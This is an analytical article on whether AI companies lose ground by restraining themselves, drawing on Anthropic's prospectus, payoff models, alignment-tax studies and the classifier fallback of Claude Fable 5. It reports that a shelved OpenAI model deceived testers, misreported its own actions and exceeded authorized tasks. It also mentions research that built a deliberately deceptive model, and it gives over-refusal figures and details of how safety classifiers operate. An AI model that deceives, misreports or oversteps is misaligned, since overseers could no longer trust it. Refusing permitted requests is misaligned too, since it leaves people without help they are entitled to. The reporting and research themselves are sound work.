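# Competitive Disadvantage from Ethical Restraint in AI Companies

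## What self-imposed ethical constraints are and why a firm might lose by them

Some companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decline to build certain products, serve certain customers or release certain models, even though the law allows it. They can lose revenue by declining, and a competitor without the same scruple may earn it instead. In October 2025, for example, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, told a conference that the company would not offer chatbots that produce erotica. "Other companies will build that," he said (Rogelberg, *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI*, 2025).

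Elon Musk had already said that Grok, the chatbot of his company xAI, could take the form of an anime-style companion for subscribers. A week before Suleyman spoke, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had promised erotic content to ChatGPT users who could prove they were adults. Only that August, Altman had said on a podcast that OpenAI tried to resist products that would "juice growth or revenue" but clash with its mission. His example, quoted in Fortune (2025), was that "we haven't put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet."

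If other companies will build the product, as Suleyman concedes, Microsoft forgoes the revenue and the product reaches the public anyway. A defender of the refusal can reply that a company should stay out of a bad business whatever its rivals do, or that staying out will be profitable in the long run. The investor Mark Cuban made a version of the second argument when he predicted on X that parents would distrust OpenAI's age checks and push their children to other chatbots.

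A handful of large developers face these choices most often. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit about a decade ago, makes ChatGPT and took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $17 billion in the same quarter, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). It is a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, is Google's AI laboratory. Microsoft has put $13 billion in money and computing power into OpenAI since 2019 and also develops its own AI. Meta, which owns Facebook, renamed its AI effort Meta Superintelligence Labs in June 2025. Microsoft launched a "superintelligence" team that November, which Fortune (2025) described as the latest case of the same rebranding.

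### Four kinds of constraint

A self-imposed constraint is a limit that a firm places on its own products, customers or pace for ethical or safety reasons, beyond what the law requires. These limits fall into four kinds.

- Limits on model behaviour govern what a model will do when someone asks. Anthropic restricts Claude's help with finding software vulnerabilities, and security professionals must apply for wider access.
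- Limits on customers and uses govern who may buy, and for what. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any company in which firms from places such as China hold more than half the ownership.
- Limits on release timing govern when a model reaches the public. OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).
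- Limits on business practice govern how the firm makes its money. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* rules out advertising in conversations with Claude.

A single decision can impose two kinds of constraint. Anthropic opened its model Mythos Preview only to selected partners and about 40 organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix security holes. This limited both who could use the model and when.

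Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In another statement, he called Anthropic the only leading developer to restrict sales to companies under Chinese control. If that is right, customers that Anthropic turned away could try its American competitors. Both claims come from Anthropic, which has an interest in looking principled, and neither shows how much of the lost business went to competitors.

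For advertising, at least, a rival's revenue figures are public. Anthropic objects that advertisers give an assistant a second motive. A user who mentions trouble sleeping might want to hear about stress or habits, while the advertiser wants to sell something. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By August the ads were earning $1 billion a year at an annualized rate, and by October they covered 89 countries, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. In December Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave a rate of $3 billion, but UDN's *OpenAI年化營收怎麼算？* explains that she extrapolated from a single day, the Cyber Monday shopping peak.

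Refusing ads would hurt OpenAI far more than it hurts Anthropic, so those billions are not a measure of Anthropic's loss. OpenAI shows ads only on its Free and Go plans, and only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay for a subscription, so ads bring in money from a large number of users who otherwise pay little or nothing. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from business contracts and subscriptions. Even at Friar's generous rate, ads would bring it about $750 million a quarter, less than a twentieth of its revenue. Anthropic calls the policy "a choice with tradeoffs" and leaves room to revisit it.

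### Legal duties and precautions that pay for themselves

A self-imposed constraint is one that the law does not require. Legal requirements seldom put a firm at a disadvantage, because competitors under the same law must meet them too. Anthropic covers the two in separate documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, sets out how the company complies with SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, and with other regulations. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023, is voluntary and describes what the company thinks good practice should be, even where that goes further than the rules. Voluntary limits can go far beyond the law. Amodei has pointed out that American agencies may buy detailed records of citizens' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and mass domestic surveillance is one of two uses of Claude that Anthropic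 refused the US military.

A precaution that saves a firm more in lawsuits, lost customers or repairs than it costs is harder to distinguish from an ethical constraint. A rough test is whether a firm with no ethical concerns would adopt the same limit. If it would, the limit is prudent, and a firm gives nothing up by adopting it.

OpenAI's erotica plan shows that the result of this test can change over time. In March 2026 the company shelved the feature indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Engineers had found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. The software that estimated users' ages got about one in ten wrong. Advisers feared unhealthy emotional attachments, and OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed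 to users' deaths. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". By then a firm without scruples might have dropped the plan too, so Microsoft's refusal five months earlier looked less like a sacrifice.

Other cases mix ethical and commercial motives from the start. Anthropic justified its ban on Chinese-controlled companies mainly by national security, but it also warned that such customers could use Claude's answers to train competing models (called distillation), which is an ordinary commercial worry. OpenAI's decision to hold back its Astra model is similar. Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) that, in internal tests, the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform.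 "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The decision kept a new product out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. But few businesses want software that oversteps its instructions and then misreports it, so the delay may also have protected sales.

Firms have to set ethical limits before they know how buyers, courts and competitors will respond, so it is often a guess whether a given limit is a sacrifice. The firm's description of its own motives is not enough to determine this.

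### Harm to outsiders and the pull of competition

Prudence gives a seller reason to prevent harms that would come back to hurt it, but many harms fall only on others. Economists call a harm that a sale inflicts on people who are neither buyer nor seller an externality, and a company that never pays for such a harm has little commercial reason to prevent it.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, examined what this means for AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They start with the example of faulty car brakes, which endanger the driver, who can sue or choose another make next time, but also pedestrians, who bought nothing. AI can likewise harm many people who didn't buy it. When a court buys software to assess people awaiting trial, a biased score hurts the accused more than the court. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in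 what people read online, are spread so thinly that nobody could hold one company liable. And a disaster could cost more than any company is able to pay, which gives its owners reason to discount the worst outcomes.

According to the paper, caution can benefit a firm as well as put it at a disadvantage. Buyers pay more for safety when they can judge it, and a safe product spares its maker lawsuits, a damaged reputation and heavy-handed regulation. People who run and staff companies also care about what their products do. On this view, a developer with no competitors would invest in safety as far as the market, the courts and regulators gave it reason to. The paper argues that these incentives are probably too weak in AI, because customers cannot inspect a complex model and even its developers struggle to predict its failures.

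The paper contrasts these benefits with several drawbacks. Testing and research take money and time. Safety measures can reduce performance, as a speed limit does for a self-driving car. A firm may turn down a lucrative product, such as a facial recognition system that threatens civil liberties. A slower firm may also lose the advantages of being first, which include customers who find switching a nuisance and early access to scarce chips, data and researchers.

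Much of the argument assumes that a firm loses something by not being first, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be true. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the rules are clear, and some studies find that they often do better. A firm that loses little by coming second also loses little by being cautious. Askell and colleagues present their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

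Suppose it does, and one company trims its safety testing to move faster. Its expected position improves and everyone else's worsens, so the others have a reason to trim too. Once they all have, their positions are roughly what they were before, but every product is more dangerous. This is a collective action problem because each firm expects to do better by being careless, even though all would be better off if all were careful. The table illustrates this with invented profits for one of two firms, and the other firm's payoffs are symmetric.

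| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | *a* = 6 | *b* = 1 |
| Firm cuts corners | *c* = 8 | *d* = 3 |

Let *p* be the probability, in the firm's estimate, that its rival will be careful. Care is the better choice when

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

With these numbers, the left side is 5*p* + 1 and the right side is 5*p* + 3, so a firm earns 2 more by cutting corners whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore cut corners and earn 3 each, though each would have earned 6 if neither had.

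Now suppose that customers turn against a firm that cuts corners while its rival is careful, so that *c* falls from 8 to 5. Care is then the better choice whenever *p* is above two thirds, so a firm will hold back only if it trusts its rival enough to do the same. A regulator could remove the need for that trust with a 3-unit fine on any firm that cuts corners. Then *c* would be 5 and *d* would be 0, and care would be the better choice at every value of *p*.

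Askell and colleagues draw from the inequality five conditions that favour cooperation: more trust that others will be careful (*p*), a larger gain when every firm is careful (*a*), a smaller loss for a firm that is careful alone (*b*), a smaller gain from exploiting that firm's caution (*c*), and a worse result when every firm cuts corners (*d*). Competitive disadvantage depends mainly on *b* and *c*. Askell and colleagues expect *c* to rise when the leading firms are nearly level, which would lower each firm's trust in the others (*p*). Formal models of AI races also study the effect of a close rival.

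Competition is not harmful in itself. A price war is also a collective action problem for the sellers, but it benefits their customers. Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, yet they do not race each other to the bottom on safety. The paper's most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe drugs expensive for the firms that sell them.

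The two-by-two table is crude, as its authors say. Firms can be more or less careful, they can cut corners without realising it, and their rivals cannot always tell whether they have kept a promise. Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can build trust and retaliate, and a one-off game probably makes cooperation look harder than it is. The paper mostly assumes that firms want only profit, though its authors do not believe this and warn that treating companies that way can help to make it true.

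Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, makes a more political objection. Hassabis has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Tegmark answers that the companies brought the race on themselves by stalling regulation for years, when they could have pressed to turn their voluntary promises into law. His objection doesn't change the payoffs, but it suggests they aren't inevitable, since the firms that complain of being trapped may have helped keep the fines at zero.

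How far a careful firm falls behind depends on three things that can't be worked out from a payoff table. The first is how much performance, how many customers and how much time the firm loses through restraint. The second is whether a rival can use what the firm gives up. A buyer whom Anthropic turns away might sign with OpenAI the next day, or might buy nothing. The third is whether restraint can benefit the firm, as Cuban expected when he imagined parents choosing a chatbot for their children.

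## How AI companies describe the cost of their own restraint

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, contains the company's most formal account of what its caution might cost. American law requires a company to file this document before it first sells shares to the public, and to tell buyers what could reduce its profits.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 lists the company's own safety measures among its risk factors, meaning things that could make the shares worth less. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, quotes the warning that these measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Anthropic also disclosed that it had recently delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by more than a month for its next frontier model, one meant to rank among the most capable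 in the world. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copied them would have the model.

Anthropic's S-1 also lists the company's limits on customers and uses among its risk factors. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company told investors that the resulting dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay or abandon purchases.

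NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic also warned that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave the danger from other developers in place despite Anthropic's own caution. An accident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic as well, according to passages in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. A careful firm may therefore bear the cost of its own precautions as well as losses caused by a rival's lack of precautions.

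In its revised prospectus, Anthropic said that its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. By the end of September it had committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The payments fall due over many years and revenue has been growing fast, but Anthropic owes most of the money regardless of demand. That leaves it less room for a slow year than a company that could cut its spending.

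In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz finds a sharper conflict in the filing. He reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having Claude do more and more of the work of building its successors, and he says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Yet Amodei has called the complete version of this process, in which a model builds the next one with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised" for any AI company. Anthropic can hold both positions if it stops short of that, but it would then be stopping where, by its own account, its competitors could gain most by continuing.

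### What the chief executives say about commercial pressure

Claude's constitution, dated January 2026, describes the values Anthropic wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic calls commercial success central to its mission because revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. The company says this success also creates competitive pressure, and that it must be willing to give up the success whenever the mission requires it. The constitution does not specify what sum or event would trigger this. Anthropic also does not want Claude to value the company's profits for their own sake.

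*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly, and says that his company has tried to put "prudence over profit". The essay argues for pacing, which means limiting the growth of AI capability to a rate that safety work can match. If the leading developers did this together, he writes, they would gain time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. On his account, then, a firm that restrains itself loses its competitive position mainly when it does so alone.

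In September, Anthropic's only unilateral commitment was to give outside evaluators access to its staff and systems. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that letting others check on the company is not the same as slowing down. By the end of November, Amodei could point to the pretraining delay, which he now put at six weeks or more. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called it "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

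When Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, Amodei promised that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. In an interview the same day, he called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* reports his comparison to a driver who used to go 60 miles an hour, gets a car that can go 200, and decides to drive at 90 while working out how to do it safely. The driver gives up more than half the available speed but still goes faster than before.

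Sam Altman of OpenAI describes the pressure as arising between companies. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), he told a New York Times conference in November that the developers were in a "race dynamic in the fog of war", and that this was bad because the moment called for more caution. He had already agreed publicly with Amodei that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that same month, so it has made at least one costly decision consistent with his statements.

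### The case for staying at the frontier

Over several years, Anthropic's leaders have made, in pieces, an argument that is supposed to reconcile caution with commercial ambition. Put together, it runs roughly as follows.

1. Several organisations can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not a careful company takes part.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on how its builders go about it.
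3. A careful company at the frontier can improve the way others build AI. A company that has dropped out mostly cannot.
4. Staying at the frontier takes enormous sums, which have to come from customers and investors.
5. A careful company should therefore protect its commercial position, and accept losses for the sake of safety as long as they do not cost it that position.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, for which Anthropic has offered several reasons. One is that safety research needs advanced models. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a project in which Anthropic researchers set out to build a deceptive version of Claude. It would have a public goal of being helpful and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, and the researchers wanted to know whether standard training would remove the deception.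 They could not run that test on a model too weak to deceive anyone. Amodei now says that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense for a similar reason. He writes that studying the dangers of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Another reason is that other companies may follow the example. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims those companies almost always take more interest in the practice afterward. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the story and likes the mechanism, but worries that candidates who want to fit in may cite whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Amodei also hopes that Anthropic's size will help it influence the industry's direction, according to Big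 Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025).

Mowshowitz's more serious objection is to the first step. When Anthropic competes to build the most capable models, it gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Powerful AI may well arrive without Anthropic, but it might arrive later, and Amodei himself thinks safety researchers could do enough with an extra year or two for the delay to matter a great deal. Anthropic can reply that its rivals also copy its good practices. Whether that makes up for the added haste depends on how good those practices are, and Mowshowitz thinks even the best of them are badly inadequate.

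The argument also leaves open how close to the front a company has to be. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei admits that a firm can set an example from second place, or from a tie for first. If that is right, a company in first place could give up its whole lead and keep most of its influence. Anthropic has been in that position. When Amodei's September essay appeared, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was calling for a slower race while winning it. Karpf meant this as a reason for distrust, but by Anthropic's own argument, it also means that the company could exercise more restraint than its rivals could without losing much influence.

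### Signs that the commercial aim has taken over

An AI company can present almost any commercial compromise as a way to protect its influence. It could release a risky model, weaken a rule or accept a questionable customer, and each time say that it would do more good as a leading company than as a minor one. Judging this argument therefore requires a test that a company could fail.

The most telling test would be a delay that set back a company already behind its competitors. Anthropic's clearest sacrifice, holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, does not meet this standard. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic's leaders made the decision when they felt they were "leading the pack". The pretraining delay is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz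 describes the third quarter as a rough patch in which Anthropic struggled against OpenAI, but he also thinks that Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, put the company back in front. Anthropic disclosed the delay a month after that release.

It would also count against a company if it loosened its safety rules whenever a competitor launched something, without new evidence that the risk had fallen. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy is the natural place to look for this. A company's own product launches are weaker evidence. Reuters' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* pointed out that Anthropic released what it called its best model ten days after Amodei's September essay, but Amodei had said that pacing did not mean a halt.

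The third step of the argument would fail if Anthropic stayed at the frontier for years and its rivals behaved no better, and its commercial success would then serve no ethical purpose. So far there is some evidence in Anthropic's favour. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that soon after Amodei promised to let in outside evaluators, Altman announced that OpenAI would do the same. Announcements are easy to make, though, so the access itself will be better evidence.

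Anthropic also wants the law to require more caution than it practices itself. It now waits 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model in research on more capable ones, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. One would expect this from a firm facing a collective action problem, and the difference may be a rough measure of how much caution Amodei thinks one company can exercise alone without falling too far behind. He calls the 14-day rule an experiment, so the wait may get longer.

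Outsiders can apply these tests only if they can see what happened. The Tech Trenches post objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough to begin. Embedded evaluators could answer much of this objection if they have access to such plans and publish what they find.

### What the legal form permits

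Anthropic's legal structure gives its leaders more freedom to accept losses than most executives have. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. In 2021 that benefit was to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Willison (2026) found that later certificates, up to 2024, refer instead to humanity's long-term benefit.

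A duty to balance the public benefit against stockholders' interests does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors can cite the public benefit to justify delaying a profitable model, or cite the stockholders, or patients whom a better model might help, to justify releasing it. Reuters reports that, in a draft of its prospectus, Anthropic told investors that its governance could produce decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. The company did not promise such decisions, and *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) notes that it gave no assurance that it would achieve its "Company Purpose".

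Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to help the company balance its mission against commercial pressure. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they can elect and remove four of the seven directors. They do not run the business, so they can influence a particular release only indirectly, by replacing directors who they think have neglected the mission.

A single special share gives Anthropic's seven founders 50.1% of the vote on ordinary stockholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The first draft of the S-1 contained no such share, according to Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), so Anthropic added it while preparing to go public. The share shields the founders from investors who might vote against an expensive precaution, but it also makes the precaution depend on the founders.

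The seven founders can abolish the trust if they all agree and a majority of the voting shareholders approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a fight over whether to hold a model back for more tests, founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the trustees. Both groups would have money at stake, since each founder's holding was worth more than $20 billion after the listing and the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion between them. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders, but they can sell their shares, and Tallarita expects the share price to add pressure by falling when a safety decision hurts profits.

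### Sincere conflict, marketing or legal caution

Legal caution explains much of the S-1. A company that omits a risk may be sued if the risk comes true, while an unnecessary warning does it little harm. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Even so, Anthropic's list was long, taking up 93 of 335 pages, or 28%, compared with about 15% of the filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI. Still, a warning that safety measures *could* slow the company down is poor evidence that Anthropic will let them do so.

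The pretraining delay is better evidence because Anthropic reported it as something it had already decided, and a false statement of fact in a prospectus carries legal risk. For that reason, even Tech Trenches, which doubts almost everything else about the announcement, believes the company did move something.

The same author makes the best case for marketing as the explanation. In October the delay was a risk to investors. Five weeks later, when the shares were on sale, Amodei published an essay that presented it to the public as responsible leadership. The shares rose about 7% that morning, though the author concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise may have had nothing to do with the essay. Anthropic released the new models it needed for its sales before the listing.

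A simple marketing account does not easily explain Anthropic's S-1. If Anthropic wanted to sell shares by advertising its danger and its virtue, the prospectus was the place to do it. But Mowshowitz's impression from the filing was that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic does seem to adjust its emphasis to its audience, as most companies do. That is a reason to discount its descriptions of itself, but it doesn't explain the delay or the months without Mythos.

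Those decisions are easier to explain if the conflict is sincere. Sincerity also fits the way Amodei keeps raising the tension in public, when a more polished salesman might deny it existed. But an executive can feel the conflict keenly and still choose revenue every time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", and he could be right even if Amodei is sincere.

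## What safeguards cost in performance, false refusals and access

Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures could slow its models' progress relative to competitors. Researchers have measured one such disadvantage by testing models before and after safety training. The losses they found range from none to more than a third of a model's score on one test.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is the performance a model loses because of safety training or safeguards. Amanda Askell, first author of the 2019 paper on cooperation, also led the 2021 work that *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits as the first study of it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as a subtraction:

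alignment tax = score before safety training − score after safety training.

They measured the alignment tax on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which have about 8 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate safe answers and then to prefer the better of two answers. After this training, Llama's score on a test of resisting harmful requests rose from 57 to nearly 100. But its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, fell from 67.28 to 43.25, a tax of 24 points. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, Llama lost only about 2 points. The alignment tax therefore depends on the task, and customers who need answers in a strict format may notice a loss that others don't.

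Sun, Zhang and colleagues trace part of the loss to interference. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that most improves safety, and some of that movement can disturb settings on which other skills depend. Their remedy is to subtract the part that interferes. Let **s** be the safety step and **u** a direction, of length 1, along which a small move would change a general skill. The corrected step is

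**s′** = **s** − (**s** · **u**)**u**.

The product **s** · **u** measures how far the step points along **u**, so the corrected step does not move in that direction. For small steps, this leaves the skill roughly intact. In practice, the method uses more than one such direction and recalculates them as the model changes. It reduced the drop in Llama's IFEval score to under 10 points, and the drop in Qwen's from 12 points to less than half a point. However, Llama also became slightly worse at resisting harmful requests, and one training run took 2 hours 56 minutes instead of 1 hour 49 minutes.

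In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a related correction, which acts only when safety and reasoning conflict, reduced the performance loss from safety training to about zero in models that reason at length before they answer. A 14-billion-parameter model, a version of Qwen trained on the output of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, averaged 73.35 on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge before safety training and 73.84 afterwards. A single extra correct answer on one of the tests, which has only 30 questions, would account for the whole gain. It matters more that the score didn't fall, since another safety method, Alpha-align, left the same model at 64.36.

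| Model and safety training | Test | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | IFEval | 67.28 | 43.25 | 24.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, corrected steps | IFEval | 67.28 | 57.67 | 9.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, standard | IFEval | 64.33 | 51.94 | 12.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, corrected steps | IFEval | 64.33 | 63.96 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B, Alpha-align | Five-test average | 73.35 | 64.36 | 8.99 |
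| DeepSeek-Qwen 14B, SAVeR² | Five-test average | 73.35 | 73.84 | −0.49 |

In each pair of rows the model stays the same and only the training recipe changes. How much performance the model loses depends on which examples the developer uses, how hard it trains on them and whether it protects other skills. The stage of training matters too. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems during pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, making up about 1% of the training text. On questions related to those documents, the model chose the misaligned of two actions 9% of the time, down from 45%. Its average on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 points.

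Model size seems to matter less. In *The Alignment Veto*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) asked 26 models survey questions about social values in the Middle East and North Africa. They define "safety tax" differently, as the refusal rate on sensitive questions minus the rate on harmless ones. Among the 17 safety-trained models whose size was public, the correlation between size and this tax was 0.169, too weak to distinguish from chance. A sample this small could miss a modest relationship. But OLMo-3 32B refused 9% of the sensitive questions after its first stage of training, 19% after the second and 36% after the third, while its size stayed the same. GPT-5 had almost no safety tax and gave the most accurate answers on the sensitive questions.

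*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a sacrifice that safety training "inevitably" requires. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews the evidence and advises against assuming that the loss is unavoidable. The newer measurements favour the view in *EvalSafetyGap*, but they come mostly from small models, and the tax on a leading company's best model could be quite different.

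Safety training can also make a model refuse many more harmless requests while barely lowering its scores on general tests. The 7-billion-parameter version of SAVeR² lost less than 1 point on the five general tests, but it refused 48% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, up from 5% before safety training. Tests of algebra and coding detect little of this problem because they contain few prompts that look dangerous. When Sun, Liu and colleagues added harmless examples to the training, the false refusal rate fell to 22%, and the average safety score fell from 99 to 96.

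### How a classifier with fallback works

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate automated system that reads requests or answers and flags those it classifies as dangerous. The model handles unflagged requests at full strength, so the safeguard affects only the flagged ones. Some of these will be legitimate, and blocking a legitimate request or sending it to a weaker model is a false refusal.

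Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. When classifiers flag a request to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it instead, which is called fallback. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how this works in the company's own apps.

1. The classifiers check the user's message and everything else the model reads, including files, web results and its memory of earlier conversations. A document the user never wrote can therefore trigger a flag.
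2. If they find nothing, Fable answers. They can still stop the answer partway through.
3. If they flag the request, an older or smaller model from Anthropic's Opus line answers it, and a notice tells the user about the switch.
4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Fable may then fall back again, because the flagged message is still part of the conversation.

Software companies that build on Claude through its programming interface get less help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the interface by default returns a refusal with a reason, and developers have to arrange any fallback themselves. Customers can also be charged for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges for requests in biology and two other categories even if they are blocked before any answer, to deter coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and it charges separately for the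 fallback answer from Opus. It says these categories have the fewest false positives.

Even a good classifier can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. As an illustration, suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day and 1 in 10,000 is dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
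| Requests a day | 10,000 | 99,990,000 |
| Flagged | 9,500 | about 500,000 |
| Let through | 500 | about 99.5 million |

Fewer than 2 in every 100 flags are correct. The reason is that harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so a small error rate on the harmless ones swamps everything else. In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *t* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, then

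share of flags that are correct = *bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Cutting *f* tenfold, to 0.05%, leaves about 50,000 false flags a day and raises the share of flags that are correct to 16%. Catching every dangerous request would barely raise that share. A company that wants to annoy fewer customers without letting more attackers through therefore has to lower *f*, and most flags would be correct only if *f* fell below about 0.01%.

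The rate of false flags also depends on whether it is measured per request or per session. At 0.5% per request, a session of ten harmless requests has a 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%, chance of at least one false flag if the flags fall at random. In practice they don't, so a biologist might get one in every session and a novelist might never get one.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for vetted partners. Fable's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model through distillation, and frontier AI development.

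Anthropic knew that the classifiers were too broad. They included what it calls a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that they block anyway so that fewer dangerous ones get through. For Fable, the company made this margin much wider than in any earlier launch. It accepted the additional false refusals because, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), narrower classifiers would have taken weeks or months longer to build, delaying the model for everyone.

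Anthropic said in its launch announcement that fallback occurred in less than 5% of sessions. Outside testers reported much higher figures, but they counted test tasks rather than customer sessions. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, saw fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long jobs that a model carries out by itself, the figure was about 35%. Test designers favor hard science questions, which the classifiers were most likely to flag. Anthropic's figure describes its ordinary customers better, but an average over sessions gives little information about the customers who had most reason to want a stronger model for science.

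Fable was close to unavailable to biologists. At launch Anthropic said that the model would fall back on "most" requests related to biology and chemistry, and in August it described almost all biology queries as blocked. The people affected included patients who wanted help with a lab result and students with a question about cells. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next-best model, still answered them, so they got help from a less capable model rather than no help.

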